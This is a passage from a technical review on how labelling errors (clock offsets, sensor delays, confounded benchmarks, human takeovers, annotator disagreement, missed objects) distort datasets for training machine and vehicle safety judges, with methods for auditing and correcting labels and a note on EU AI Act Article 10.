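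Experimenters can also label a run by what they did to the machine. In *AURSAD*, Leporowski, Tola and colleagues (2021) had a robot drive screws whose threads they had damaged with a file, and placed washers over some holes as unwanted extra parts. Labelling this way avoids inferring the cause from the readings. However, a deliberate fault may have no effect, as with the altered programs in the water-plant study. Petersen and colleagues removed 5,138 of their 37,500 simulated runs because the fault left no measurable trace. They acknowledge that this biases the remaining data towards easily detected faults.

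### A clock error of 100 ms

Suppose a robot arm moves down towards a table and receives a new command every 0.1 s. It can stop almost at once, and the safety requirement is that it must not touch the table. The arm touches the table 0.26 s after the recording starts, while it is carrying out the command sent at 0.2 s. At 0.3 s, the controller tells it to move up. A pressure pad on the table records the contact, but the pad's clock is 100 ms fast, so the log puts the contact at 0.36 s:

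| Command sent at | Command | Correct label | Label from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Move down | Valid | Valid |
| 0.2 s | Move down | Invalid | Valid |
| 0.3 s | Move up | Valid | Invalid |

One clock error has produced both a false-valid and a false-invalid label. If the offset is the same throughout the log, every similar contact produces the same two errors, so averaging over more contacts does not remove them. The judge then learns to reject the command that moves the arm away from the table.

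The two devices' clocks may drift apart during a recording. If one runs fast by 20 parts per million, it gains 100 ms in about 83 minutes. The engineer can tap the arm against the pad at the beginning and end of each recording. The difference between the times the two devices record for a tap is the offset, and the change in offset from the first tap to the last is the drift. If the timing is still uncertain by 20 ms after correction, contacts within 20 ms of a change of command should stay unlabelled.

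Even with accurate clocks, a label can be wrong if a sensor detects the event late. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a mobile robot drove into a test dummy at 0.22 m/s, and the estimated force took 105 ms to reach the collision threshold. In the example with the table, this delay would move the label to the wrong command, as the faulty clock did.

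Petersen and colleagues compared the stage labels in their recordings with the physical events. The label for closing the gripper came 0.08 s before the gripper closed on the UR3 and 0.26 s before on the KUKA arm. The label for releasing the object came 0.16 s early on the UR3 and 0.46 s early on the KUKA. These errors are below 2% of the task's duration, so they hardly matter for recognising stages. But at the KUKA's 80 readings per second, 0.46 s covers about 37 readings, enough to put a label on the wrong command.

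### Detecting collisions in recorded runs

Brockmann and colleagues' dataset, voraus-AD, contains 2,122 robot runs of about 11 s each, with 130 signals each recorded 500 times per second. In 755 of the runs, they deliberately caused one of 12 types of anomaly. They chose subtle anomalies that the robot's own safety system would not detect, such as collisions with foam, hanging cables and empty cardboard boxes.

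Petersen and colleagues used 948 normal runs from this dataset to train a network that predicts the torque of the six motors from the commanded positions, speeds and accelerations. The anomaly score is the average difference between the predicted torque and the torque the robot estimates. This method is the same as subtracting a predicted current. The table compares the network's AUROC with those of two methods that use all 130 signals. One is a hidden Markov model, which describes a run as a series of unobserved states. The other is MVT-Flow, Brockmann and colleagues' own network, which estimates how likely a run's readings would be if the run were normal.

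| Type of anomaly | Predicted motor torque | Hidden Markov model | MVT-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with foam (72 runs) | 74.7 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| Collision with cables (48 runs) | 67.6 | 91.8 | 84.7 |
| Collision with cardboard (22 runs) | 76.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 83.2 | 87.4 | 93.6 |

The torque network did worst on short contacts, which Petersen and colleagues attribute to its design, because it processes each moment without using earlier ones. The average rose to 94.8 when they trained the network to predict the readings of the torque sensors in the joints instead. It fell to 61.3 when the network predicted joint positions and speeds, because errors in position contain very little information about the load.

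These AUROC scores do not give the rates of misses and false alarms at a particular threshold. If the detector's outputs for normal and collision runs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90 means that a threshold with 1% false alarms catches only about 30% of the collisions. Allowing 10% false alarms raises this to about 70%. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) says that collision detectors based on equations of the robot's motion need threshold tuning and are sensitive to noise, and gives these weaknesses as reasons to use learned detectors.

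These detectors score a run after it has ended, so none of them is a safety judge. An engineer could use them to find collisions and then label the commands that led to each collision, but voraus-AD has only one label per run. In one run, the arm hit the foam after about 8.45 s, so copying the label to every moment would mark more than eight seconds of ordinary movement as anomalous. An anomaly also isn't necessarily dangerous. Runs count as anomalies when the can is empty and weighs 41 g instead of the normal 241 g, although the lighter can puts less strain on the arm.

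The dataset also contains no normal cold starts, when cold grease raises the current. Brockmann and colleagues let the robot warm up for half an hour before each recording to exclude the effects of temperature. A detector trained on these runs may therefore misclassify high current from cold grease as a sign of a worn joint.

### Faults in recorded benchmarks

If an engineer records normal runs on one day and faulty ones on another, a detector can learn to recognise the day instead of the fault. Petersen and colleagues found this problem in their own recordings, where the date, the robot's program and its speed setting partly predicted the fault label. All 1,072 runs of the UR3 robot in one session contained faults, while all 393 in another were normal. Petersen and colleagues therefore tested fault detectors only within sessions that contained both normal and faulty runs.

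Speed was still a problem in the KUKA test session, because two of its four fault types coincided with a different speed setting. Leaving these two out lowered the published scores:

| Training data | AUROC, all four fault types | AUROC, the two types unaffected by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same KUKA session | 0.90 | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| UR3 recordings | 0.70 | 0.45 and 0.67 |

Much of the UR3-trained detector's score on the other arm came from the difference in speed, so the score overstated how well the detector transferred. Adding recordings from other sessions did not help either, changing the AUROC by between −0.10 and +0.04. About three-quarters of the extra UR3 runs and two-thirds of the extra KUKA runs came from sessions with only one kind of label, so a detector could learn to recognise the session instead of the anomaly. Brockmann and colleagues reduced this risk in their test set by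 alternating normal and anomalous recordings.

The way experimenters create a fault can also make it recognisable. In one version of AURSAD's missing-screw fault, the screwdriver waits for 50 ms when it should loosen a screw from the first plate. A detector that receives the whole run could learn to recognise the missing loosening step and ignore the robot's later attempt to tighten the absent screw. For voraus-AD, Brockmann and colleagues produced wrong gripping positions by adding a delay to the robot's software. MVT-Flow separated these 12 runs perfectly from normal ones, but it may have detected the delay rather than the wrong gripping position.

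Some labels are wrong because of how a dataset defines its categories. Petersen and colleagues describe loosening a screw as a normal phase of the task, but they count it as one of their 27 anomaly types to match AURSAD's labels. An engineer who converted every anomaly label to "invalid" would teach a judge to reject normal loosening.

FactoryNet's simulated runs also contain a timing error. They store each commanded joint position one step (8 ms on the UR3) ahead of the measured position, so the arm seems to follow its commands three to six times less accurately than the real robot does. Petersen and colleagues tested how timing affects the detection of one fault, a changed payload on the UR3. A detector trained on simulated differences between commanded and measured positions reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on real runs. When the simulator also reproduced the timing of the real log, the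 detector reached 0.76 to 0.79. Detectors that used motor current scored 0.91 to 0.98 once the simulator had been adjusted to match that fault. These results cover one fault on one robot, and the main dataset still contains the timing error.

### Accident-free driving labelled safe

Driving records contain far more uneventful trips than accidents, so researchers may be tempted to label everything in an accident-free trip as safe. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, did this with DeepAccident, a collection of camera recordings from cars simulated in CARLA. Yang and Sibai did not have the program that generated the traffic, so they could not rerun a scene with a different command, just as they could not with a recording from a real road.

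They identified the first frame of each collision by hand. They labelled all commands from that frame onwards unsafe, along with those in the five frames (half a second) before it. They labelled all other commands safe, including every command in an accident-free run.

Yang and Sibai acknowledge that commands more than half a second before a collision may also have been unsafe. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 13.8 m to stop if its brakes slow it at 7 m/s². If it cannot steer around an obstacle, the collision becomes unavoidable 1.0 s before contact, and half of the commands after that point get a false-valid label. Half a second is about right at 25 km/h, but at 100 km/h the collision becomes unavoidable 2.0 s before contact. Yang and Sibai also labelled the car's state as safe during the half second before a collision, though they acknowledge that it may already have been unsafe.

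Luck can also make labels wrong, because an unsafe command that doesn't lead to a collision is labelled safe, as Yang and Sibai explain. Suppose the cart approaches a gate instead of a wall, and the gate opens in time on nine approaches out of ten. The controller always holds speed for half a second from 3.0 m away, which leaves the cart too little room to stop. The command is labelled safe in all nine runs without a crash, so a judge trained only on those runs learns a risk of 0. Including the crash gives the correct risk of 10%.

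Yang and Sibai's data did include crashes, but they repeated the unsafe segments ten times in training to balance the two classes. Doing the same with the gate would raise the learned risk to 53% (10 of 19), and the engineer would have to correct for the repetition before setting a threshold. The log can also help find lucky commands. If the gate was still closed when the controller held speed at 3.0 m, the controller was relying on it to open.

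Accident-free or not, each recorded state comes with only one command. If every driver in the data brakes for a pedestrian, there are no examples of what happens when a driver accelerates there. Yang and Sibai write that the model therefore cannot learn to separate safe from unsafe commands in the same state. They trained three types of filter, including an adapted version of iDBF that used the labelled unsafe examples instead of inventing them. SABLAS also gives each state a safety score, while the discriminating-hyperplane method directly learns a boundary between safe and unsafe commands. The table shows their errors with VC-1, an image network pre-trained on data from robots and other control tasks:

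| Filter | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| iDBF | 55.5% | 7.6% |
| SABLAS | 46.4% | 13.3% |
| Discriminating hyperplane | 8.2% | 73.2% |

The first two filters missed about half of the unsafe commands. Their verdicts depended mainly on the state rather than the command. Yang and Sibai blame inaccurate learned models of the car's motion, and say the dataset and its labels are a likely cause of the filters' weaknesses. The third filter caught most unsafe commands but rejected nearly three-quarters of the safe ones, so a fallback would drive most of the time. All these figures measure agreement with labels made by the same faulty rule, so the true error rates could be higher or lower.

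The published table may contain an error. When the filters received the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles, iDBF and the hyperplane method have identical results for classifying commands, down to the last decimal of each average and spread. Two different methods are very unlikely to produce the same six numbers, so one row was probably copied from the other.

To test whether a judge's risk estimate depends on the command, an engineer can take a recorded state in which the car braked for an obstacle, replace the braking command with full acceleration, and run the judge again. If the estimate hardly changes, the judge has learned to recognise dangerous situations but not dangerous commands.

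### Human takeovers as labels

When a person supervises a controller, takeovers are an easily collected but unreliable sign that the controller's last command was invalid. People also take over because they are nervous, want a different route or have reached the end of a test. For example, if the operator takes over when the cart is 6.0 m from the wall, holding speed for another half second would still have been valid, because the cart needs only 3.6 m.

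Other takeovers come too late. Suppose the operator recognises the danger when the cart is 3.6 m from the wall but needs half a second to react. The cart is then 1.6 m from the wall, the shortest distance in which it can stop. If only the command at the moment of the takeover is labelled invalid, the commands to hold speed as the cart moved from 3.6 m to 1.6 m are still labelled valid. If the operator reacts slightly more slowly, the cart hits the wall despite the takeover. Operators may also fail to notice an invalid output, particularly after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

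Unnecessary takeovers can make up most of the invalid labels even if they are rare. For example, if 50 of 100,000 outputs are invalid, the operator might take over at 40 of these and at 60 valid ones. Only 0.06% of the valid outputs would then have a wrong label, but 60 of the 100 outputs labelled invalid would be valid. The operator would also have missed ten of the 50 invalid outputs, so the false-valid rate would be 20%.

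A takeover also makes it hard to check whether it was necessary, because it stops the controller from carrying out its command, as the simulator's veto does in the Fanuc design. If the operator brakes at 6.0 m and the cart stops safely, the recording does not show whether the controller would have braked in time. The engineer can test the proposed command in a simulator started from the recorded state, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

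A takeover is safer to use as a reason to examine a recording than as a label. The log should contain the controller's proposed command, the operator's command and the reason for the takeover, which the operator can choose from a short list immediately afterwards. The last few seconds before the takeover can stay unlabelled until someone applies the stopping-distance test to them. A sample of recordings without takeovers needs the same test to find any invalid outputs that the operator missed.

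### Records that make changes traceable

People can also alter logs and labels on purpose, for example to hide a fault or make a judge accept dangerous commands. Good records make such changes visible and help engineers undo honest mistakes.

The original log should be read-only, with labels in a separate file. Each label should include the time window it covers, the sensor or person it came from, the version of the labelling rule and the clock correction used. When someone corrects a label, the old one should stay in the file, and a new entry should record who changed it, when and why. A separate list should record which version of the labels each judge was trained on, so that engineers know which judges to retrain after a correction.

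Petersen and colleagues keep all released versions of their dataset and publish corrections as numbered updates. The public files contain some calculated values, but the raw recordings are available on request. Where a sensor briefly failed, the team filled the gap with a straight line between the neighbouring readings. This affects less than 0.1% of the time steps, but it can erase a short contact, so a log for a safety judge should mark filled-in readings.

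To detect secret changes, a program can calculate a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anything in the entry changes. Each new entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so someone who alters an old label has to recalculate every later hash. The last hash will then no longer match a copy stored elsewhere, as long as nobody who can edit the labels has access to that copy.

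Hashes cannot show whether a label was correct when someone first entered it, or whether someone kept an embarrassing run out of the file. If the machine numbers each run when it starts, a deleted recording leaves a gap in the sequence.

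## Audits of the people and models that assign labels

An audit checks labels against a stronger source, such as a panel of experts or a second, slower look at the recordings. In one audit, the best of 13 vision-language models misjudged about a quarter of robot attempts. Audits of human labels have found many objects in driving data that labelers had missed, and experts often disagree about how dangerous a traffic situation is. Software can flag suspect labels, but an engineer who deletes them without review may lose the rare invalid examples that are most important for training a safety judge.

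### Models that judge robot attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how often vision-language models correctly label a recorded robot attempt as a success or a failure. It used 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. About three-quarters of the failures were neither staged nor edited. The reference labels come from the original sources. The team inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label.

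Six of the 13 models were general-purpose, two had extra training for robot work, and five had extra training to detect failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Average over sources | Easiest source | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
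| Guardian (failure detector) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B (failure detector) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, for example whether a peg was fully in its hole. Such details may fill only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the important region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone.

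All five failure detectors scored below the general models they were built from. Guardian, from Pacaud and colleagues, scored only slightly below its base model overall, but outside its own two test sets it scored 0.596 against the base model's 0.639. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. It classifies almost every attempt as a failure, so it scores well on that set but no better than chance on a balanced one.

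### Which way the models lean

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The researchers mostly read Gemma's reasoning, however, followed no fixed protocol, and say these observations have no statistical support.

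Their figures on shared errors suggest that the direction depends on the model. RoboFAC-7B's errors are nearly all successes that it called failures, so any error another model shares with it is almost certainly of that kind. The published overlaps imply that Gemini shares about a quarter of its errors with RoboFAC-7B and Gemma about two-thirds. Combining this with the balanced accuracies gives rough error rates:

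| Model | Failures called successes | Successes called failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15% | 33% |

One of the 14 sources contains only failures, and its results fit this estimate. Gemini recognised 12 of the 30 failures and Gemma recognised 22. So Gemini does lean towards "success", but Gemma, the model whose reasoning the team read, seems to lean towards "failure".

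Error rates this high would badly distort a judge. If a judge learned from Gemini's labels and the errors were random, its learned probability of failure would always fall between 0.16 and 0.64, according to the formula from the theory section. With a threshold of 0.1, it would reject everything. In practice the errors cluster in contact tasks, so no single threshold would correct them.

The test may also be easier than real labelling, because the team left out attempts that several sources had graded as partly successful. But newer models may do better. These verdicts are about task completion, not safety.

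### What a check of 50 verdicts can establish

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether vision-language models refuse ordinary instructions that would cause harm in a particular scene, such as lighting a candle under a curtain. When a model controlled a simulated robot step by step, a program scored the outcome from the simulator's state. When the model gave only a written answer or a plan, there was no simulator state to check, so a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the response against a written rubric.

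Alt checked this second model by labelling a random 50 of the 12,658 answers it had scored, without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer. Alt's labels matched the second model's in 48 cases (96%, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%). The sample is therefore consistent with a disagreement rate anywhere from one answer in a hundred to one in eight. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either side would take roughly 1,500 answers.

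The check gives even less information about the precision of "unsafe" verdicts, a limitation Alt acknowledges. Only three of the 50 answers had one, and Alt disagreed with two of them, both about the candle. One confirmed verdict out of three gives an interval of 6% to 79%. The evidence on "safe" verdicts is better. Where the task involved a hazard, Alt agreed with all 33 of them, although up to about 9% of such verdicts could still be wrong. An engineer with time for only 50 labels would learn more by drawing 25 answers from each kind of verdict.

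Larger audits can support stronger claims. *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam videos, includes a check of 225 segments that found no wrong day or night labels, which gives an interval of 0 to 1.7% for the error rate, though day and night are easy to tell apart. For *PlanContext* (2026), a test of driving decisions, three reviewers checked 11,500 automated verdicts and disagreed with about 0.7%. These verdicts cover 23 models on the same 500 scenes, so one confusing scene could produce up to 23 related errors.

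### Why one annotator is not enough

With a single annotator, nobody can measure the annotator's errors. If Alt had mislabelled 4% of the answers, a perfect model would have scored 96%. Alt also designed the benchmark, so a mistake in a rubric could lead both Alt and the model to the same wrong label. Some answers had no clear label. For example, a model might propose putting a knife in a knife block that was neither shown nor mentioned in the scene.

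A second annotator makes it possible to measure agreement, but a high figure can be misleading when invalid examples are rare. In *SameFact* (2026), two annotators checked 120 pairs of safety scenarios on five questions each and agreed on 96.0% of the 600 judgements. Most answers were "pass", so on several questions Cohen's kappa was low or zero. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

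κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators label 100 controller outputs, and each marks two as invalid, but they choose different ones. They agree on 96 outputs, all of which they marked valid. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961, so kappa is about −0.02. If they had one invalid output in common, agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would rise to 0.49. With so few invalid examples, neither agreement nor kappa is reliable, and the engineer needs to have both annotators label more invalid outputs.

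The annotators should also record their labels before they discuss them. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver warnings, replaced its two planned independent raters with a five-member committee that discussed each case, so it has no estimate of how much individual raters disagree.

### Disagreement among people who judge driving

People agree more about what is in a scene than about how risky it is. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between two raters, measured by kappa, was 0.927 on whether a stop sign was present, 0.688 on traffic density and 0.325 on visibility at an intersection.

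*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes a task closer to a safety judge's. Three people reviewed cases in which a car's automatic emergency braking had activated and rated several things, including how likely a collision was and whether the intervention was desirable. All three gave the same rating in just over two-thirds of cases. The paper suggests that limited visual information was part of the reason they disagreed on the rest.

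Three people who are each independently wrong 12% of the time on a yes-or-no question would all agree about this often (0.88³ + 0.12³ ≈ 0.68). Their majority vote would be wrong only 4% of the time. But if all three lack the same camera view, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the vote will help much less.

Official records are uncertain too. In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives* (2025), experts reread crash reports that might be in the wrong category. One expert agreed with the recorded category for 70% of these reports and another for 56%. The rates do not apply to crash records in general because these reports were already suspect.

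*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) found that disagreement can be worst where errors matter most. Three experts rated chatbot answers, and only about 27% of the variation in single ratings came from real differences between the answers. Mental health is a very different field from machine control, and none of these studies measured how accurately people label individual machine commands.

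### Objects that human annotators missed

Northcutt and colleagues used software to find suspect labels in the test sets of ten standard datasets, then had people check them (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average.

In driving data, the most common error is an unlabelled object, which can create a false-valid label for a safety judge. If an annotator misses a pedestrian, a program that calculates safety from the annotated objects will treat the road as empty and mark a command to keep driving as valid.

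Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, examined data that professional labelling companies had annotated. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They also thoroughly checked one 15-second scene of their own and found 24 objects that the annotators had missed.

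Their program, Fixy, looks for objects that a detection network follows from frame to frame but no person has labelled. It ranks them by how plausible their size and speed are. In the 15-second scene, it found 18 of the 24 missing objects. In another case, it found a motorcycle that was close to the car and visible for less than a second. Both the annotators and the organisation's internal audit had missed it, so even an expert audit is an imperfect standard.

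Later work rechecked KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with inaccurate outlines. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues then relabelled KITTI and three other datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), with at least 11 people judging each object. This raised the number of labelled objects in KITTI by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348.

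That increase overstates the number of serious mistakes, because many of the new objects were small or lay in areas deliberately left unlabelled in KITTI. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high with a label probability of at least 80%, Penquitt and colleagues found 961 missing objects, or 2.4% of the original number. Experts who reviewed a sample of the KITTI images found that 11.6% of the visible objects were still missing from the new labels.

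A suggested answer can influence annotators. For kitchen objects in the COCO image dataset, showing a suggested class raised the share of people who chose it by 16.8 percentage points. There was no such effect in the KITTI dataset. To be safe, someone who rechecks a label for a safety judge should give an answer before seeing the old one.

Wrong labels have causes besides carelessness. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) also blamed unclear requirements, tiredness and the lack of a feedback process to stop errors recurring. The reviewers for *PlanContext* found an unclear rule in NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. NAVSIM labels a route "left" or "right" if its centreline shifts more than 2 m sideways within 20 m, so some lane changes get a direction label and others do not. Replacing the annotators would not fix this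 inconsistency, because the rule causes it.

### How software finds suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so engineers use three kinds of evidence to decide which ones to check first.

- **Held-out predictions.** Confident learning, a method that Yue and Jha describe, divides the data into parts and trains a model on all but one. The model then predicts the labels in the remaining part, and the process repeats until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A label that strongly contradicts the prediction is suspect. The method allows for models being more confident about some classes than others.
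- **Training loss.** Yue and Jha's program, CTRL, looks for labels that a network is slow to fit. It does this separately for each labelled class, because some classes are harder to learn than others.
- **Disagreement between annotators.** Examples with conflicting labels need another look, and an algorithm such as Dawid–Skene can estimate which annotators are more reliable.

Methods that are good at finding artificial label errors can do much worse on real ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published methods on the real errors in their four datasets, and a simpler approach beat all three on every dataset. It took the objects that a detection network had found but nobody had labelled, and ranked them by the network's confidence. Even this approach found only 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 43% of the objects it flagged were not errors.

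### Rare examples that look like mistakes

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 examples in which the cart is 3.8 m from the wall and the controller proposes to hold speed. In 990 of them the cart is light and the output is valid, while in the other ten it carries a heavy load and the output is invalid. The motor current reveals the load, so a judge could learn the difference from enough examples.

With only ten heavy carts, however, a model may learn that holding speed at 3.8 m is always valid. Its held-out prediction then contradicts the correct "invalid" label, and the loss on these examples stays high for a long time. If three people label the video and only one checks the motor current, a majority vote will be wrong too. All three kinds of evidence would mark the same correct labels as errors, so their agreement does not prove that a label is wrong.

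CTRL's comparison within each class would not prevent this. It can stop the program from removing invalid examples merely because they are harder to learn than valid ones, but the heavy carts are unusual even among invalid examples.

Deleting suspect labels can make a dataset look better while removing examples the judge needs. Suppose 9,900 valid and 100 invalid outputs are labelled with a 1% error rate in both directions, so 99 valid outputs are labelled invalid and one invalid output is labelled valid. A program deletes 89 of the mislabelled valid outputs, along with 20 correctly labelled invalid outputs that were the only examples of heavy carts. The share of correct labels rises from 99.0% to 99.9%, but the judge can no longer learn about heavy carts from the dataset.

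*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. Engineers should therefore use these methods to choose examples for rechecking, and keep every "invalid" label until a stronger method, such as a look-ahead test, shows that it is wrong. If there are too many examples to check, engineers can start with the "valid" labels they suspect are false, because a judge trained on false "valid" labels learns to miss danger.

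### Measuring the harm from wrong labels

An error rate alone does not show how much the errors affect a judge. Schnitzer and colleagues propose a direct test for their driverless train:

1. Take a dataset with accurate labels and make a copy with deliberate errors.
2. Train the same type of model on each version, with the same settings.
3. Test both models on separate data with accurate labels.
4. Check that the average difference in performance is below a limit chosen in advance.

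They leave the limit to a team of safety, AI and domain experts. Besides this test, they propose that annotators pass a separate one on the labelling guidelines and that people review a set percentage of the labels.

The deliberate errors used in a test have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the real labels come from the rule that ignores the cart's braking distance. With distances evenly spread between 0 and 10 m, that rule mislabels 16% of the examples. If an engineer instead flips 16% of the labels at random, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 and enough data still decides every case correctly, so the test shows no harm. Schnitzer and colleagues also consider systematic errors more dangerous than random ones. The real labels should therefore be audited first to show which errors to copy.

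For a safety judge, the comparison should report misses and false alarms separately. Measuring misses requires many invalid examples. The comparison will not detect an error present in both training sets and in the test data.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. It also requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning the data. It sets no maximum error rate, so a manufacturer has to justify why the remaining errors are acceptable. An audit or the comparison above could supply evidence for this.

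An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Whether Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to a machine's safety judge depends on the product. A judge that can stop a dangerous movement is probably a safety component, but under the Act's product rule it is high-risk only if EU law also requires an independent body to assess the product. For cars, the Act leaves such requirements to vehicle-approval law, so Article 10 does not apply directly. Industrial machines have their own EU safety regulation, and their manufacturers need to check the amended Act to see which of the two laws governs their training data.
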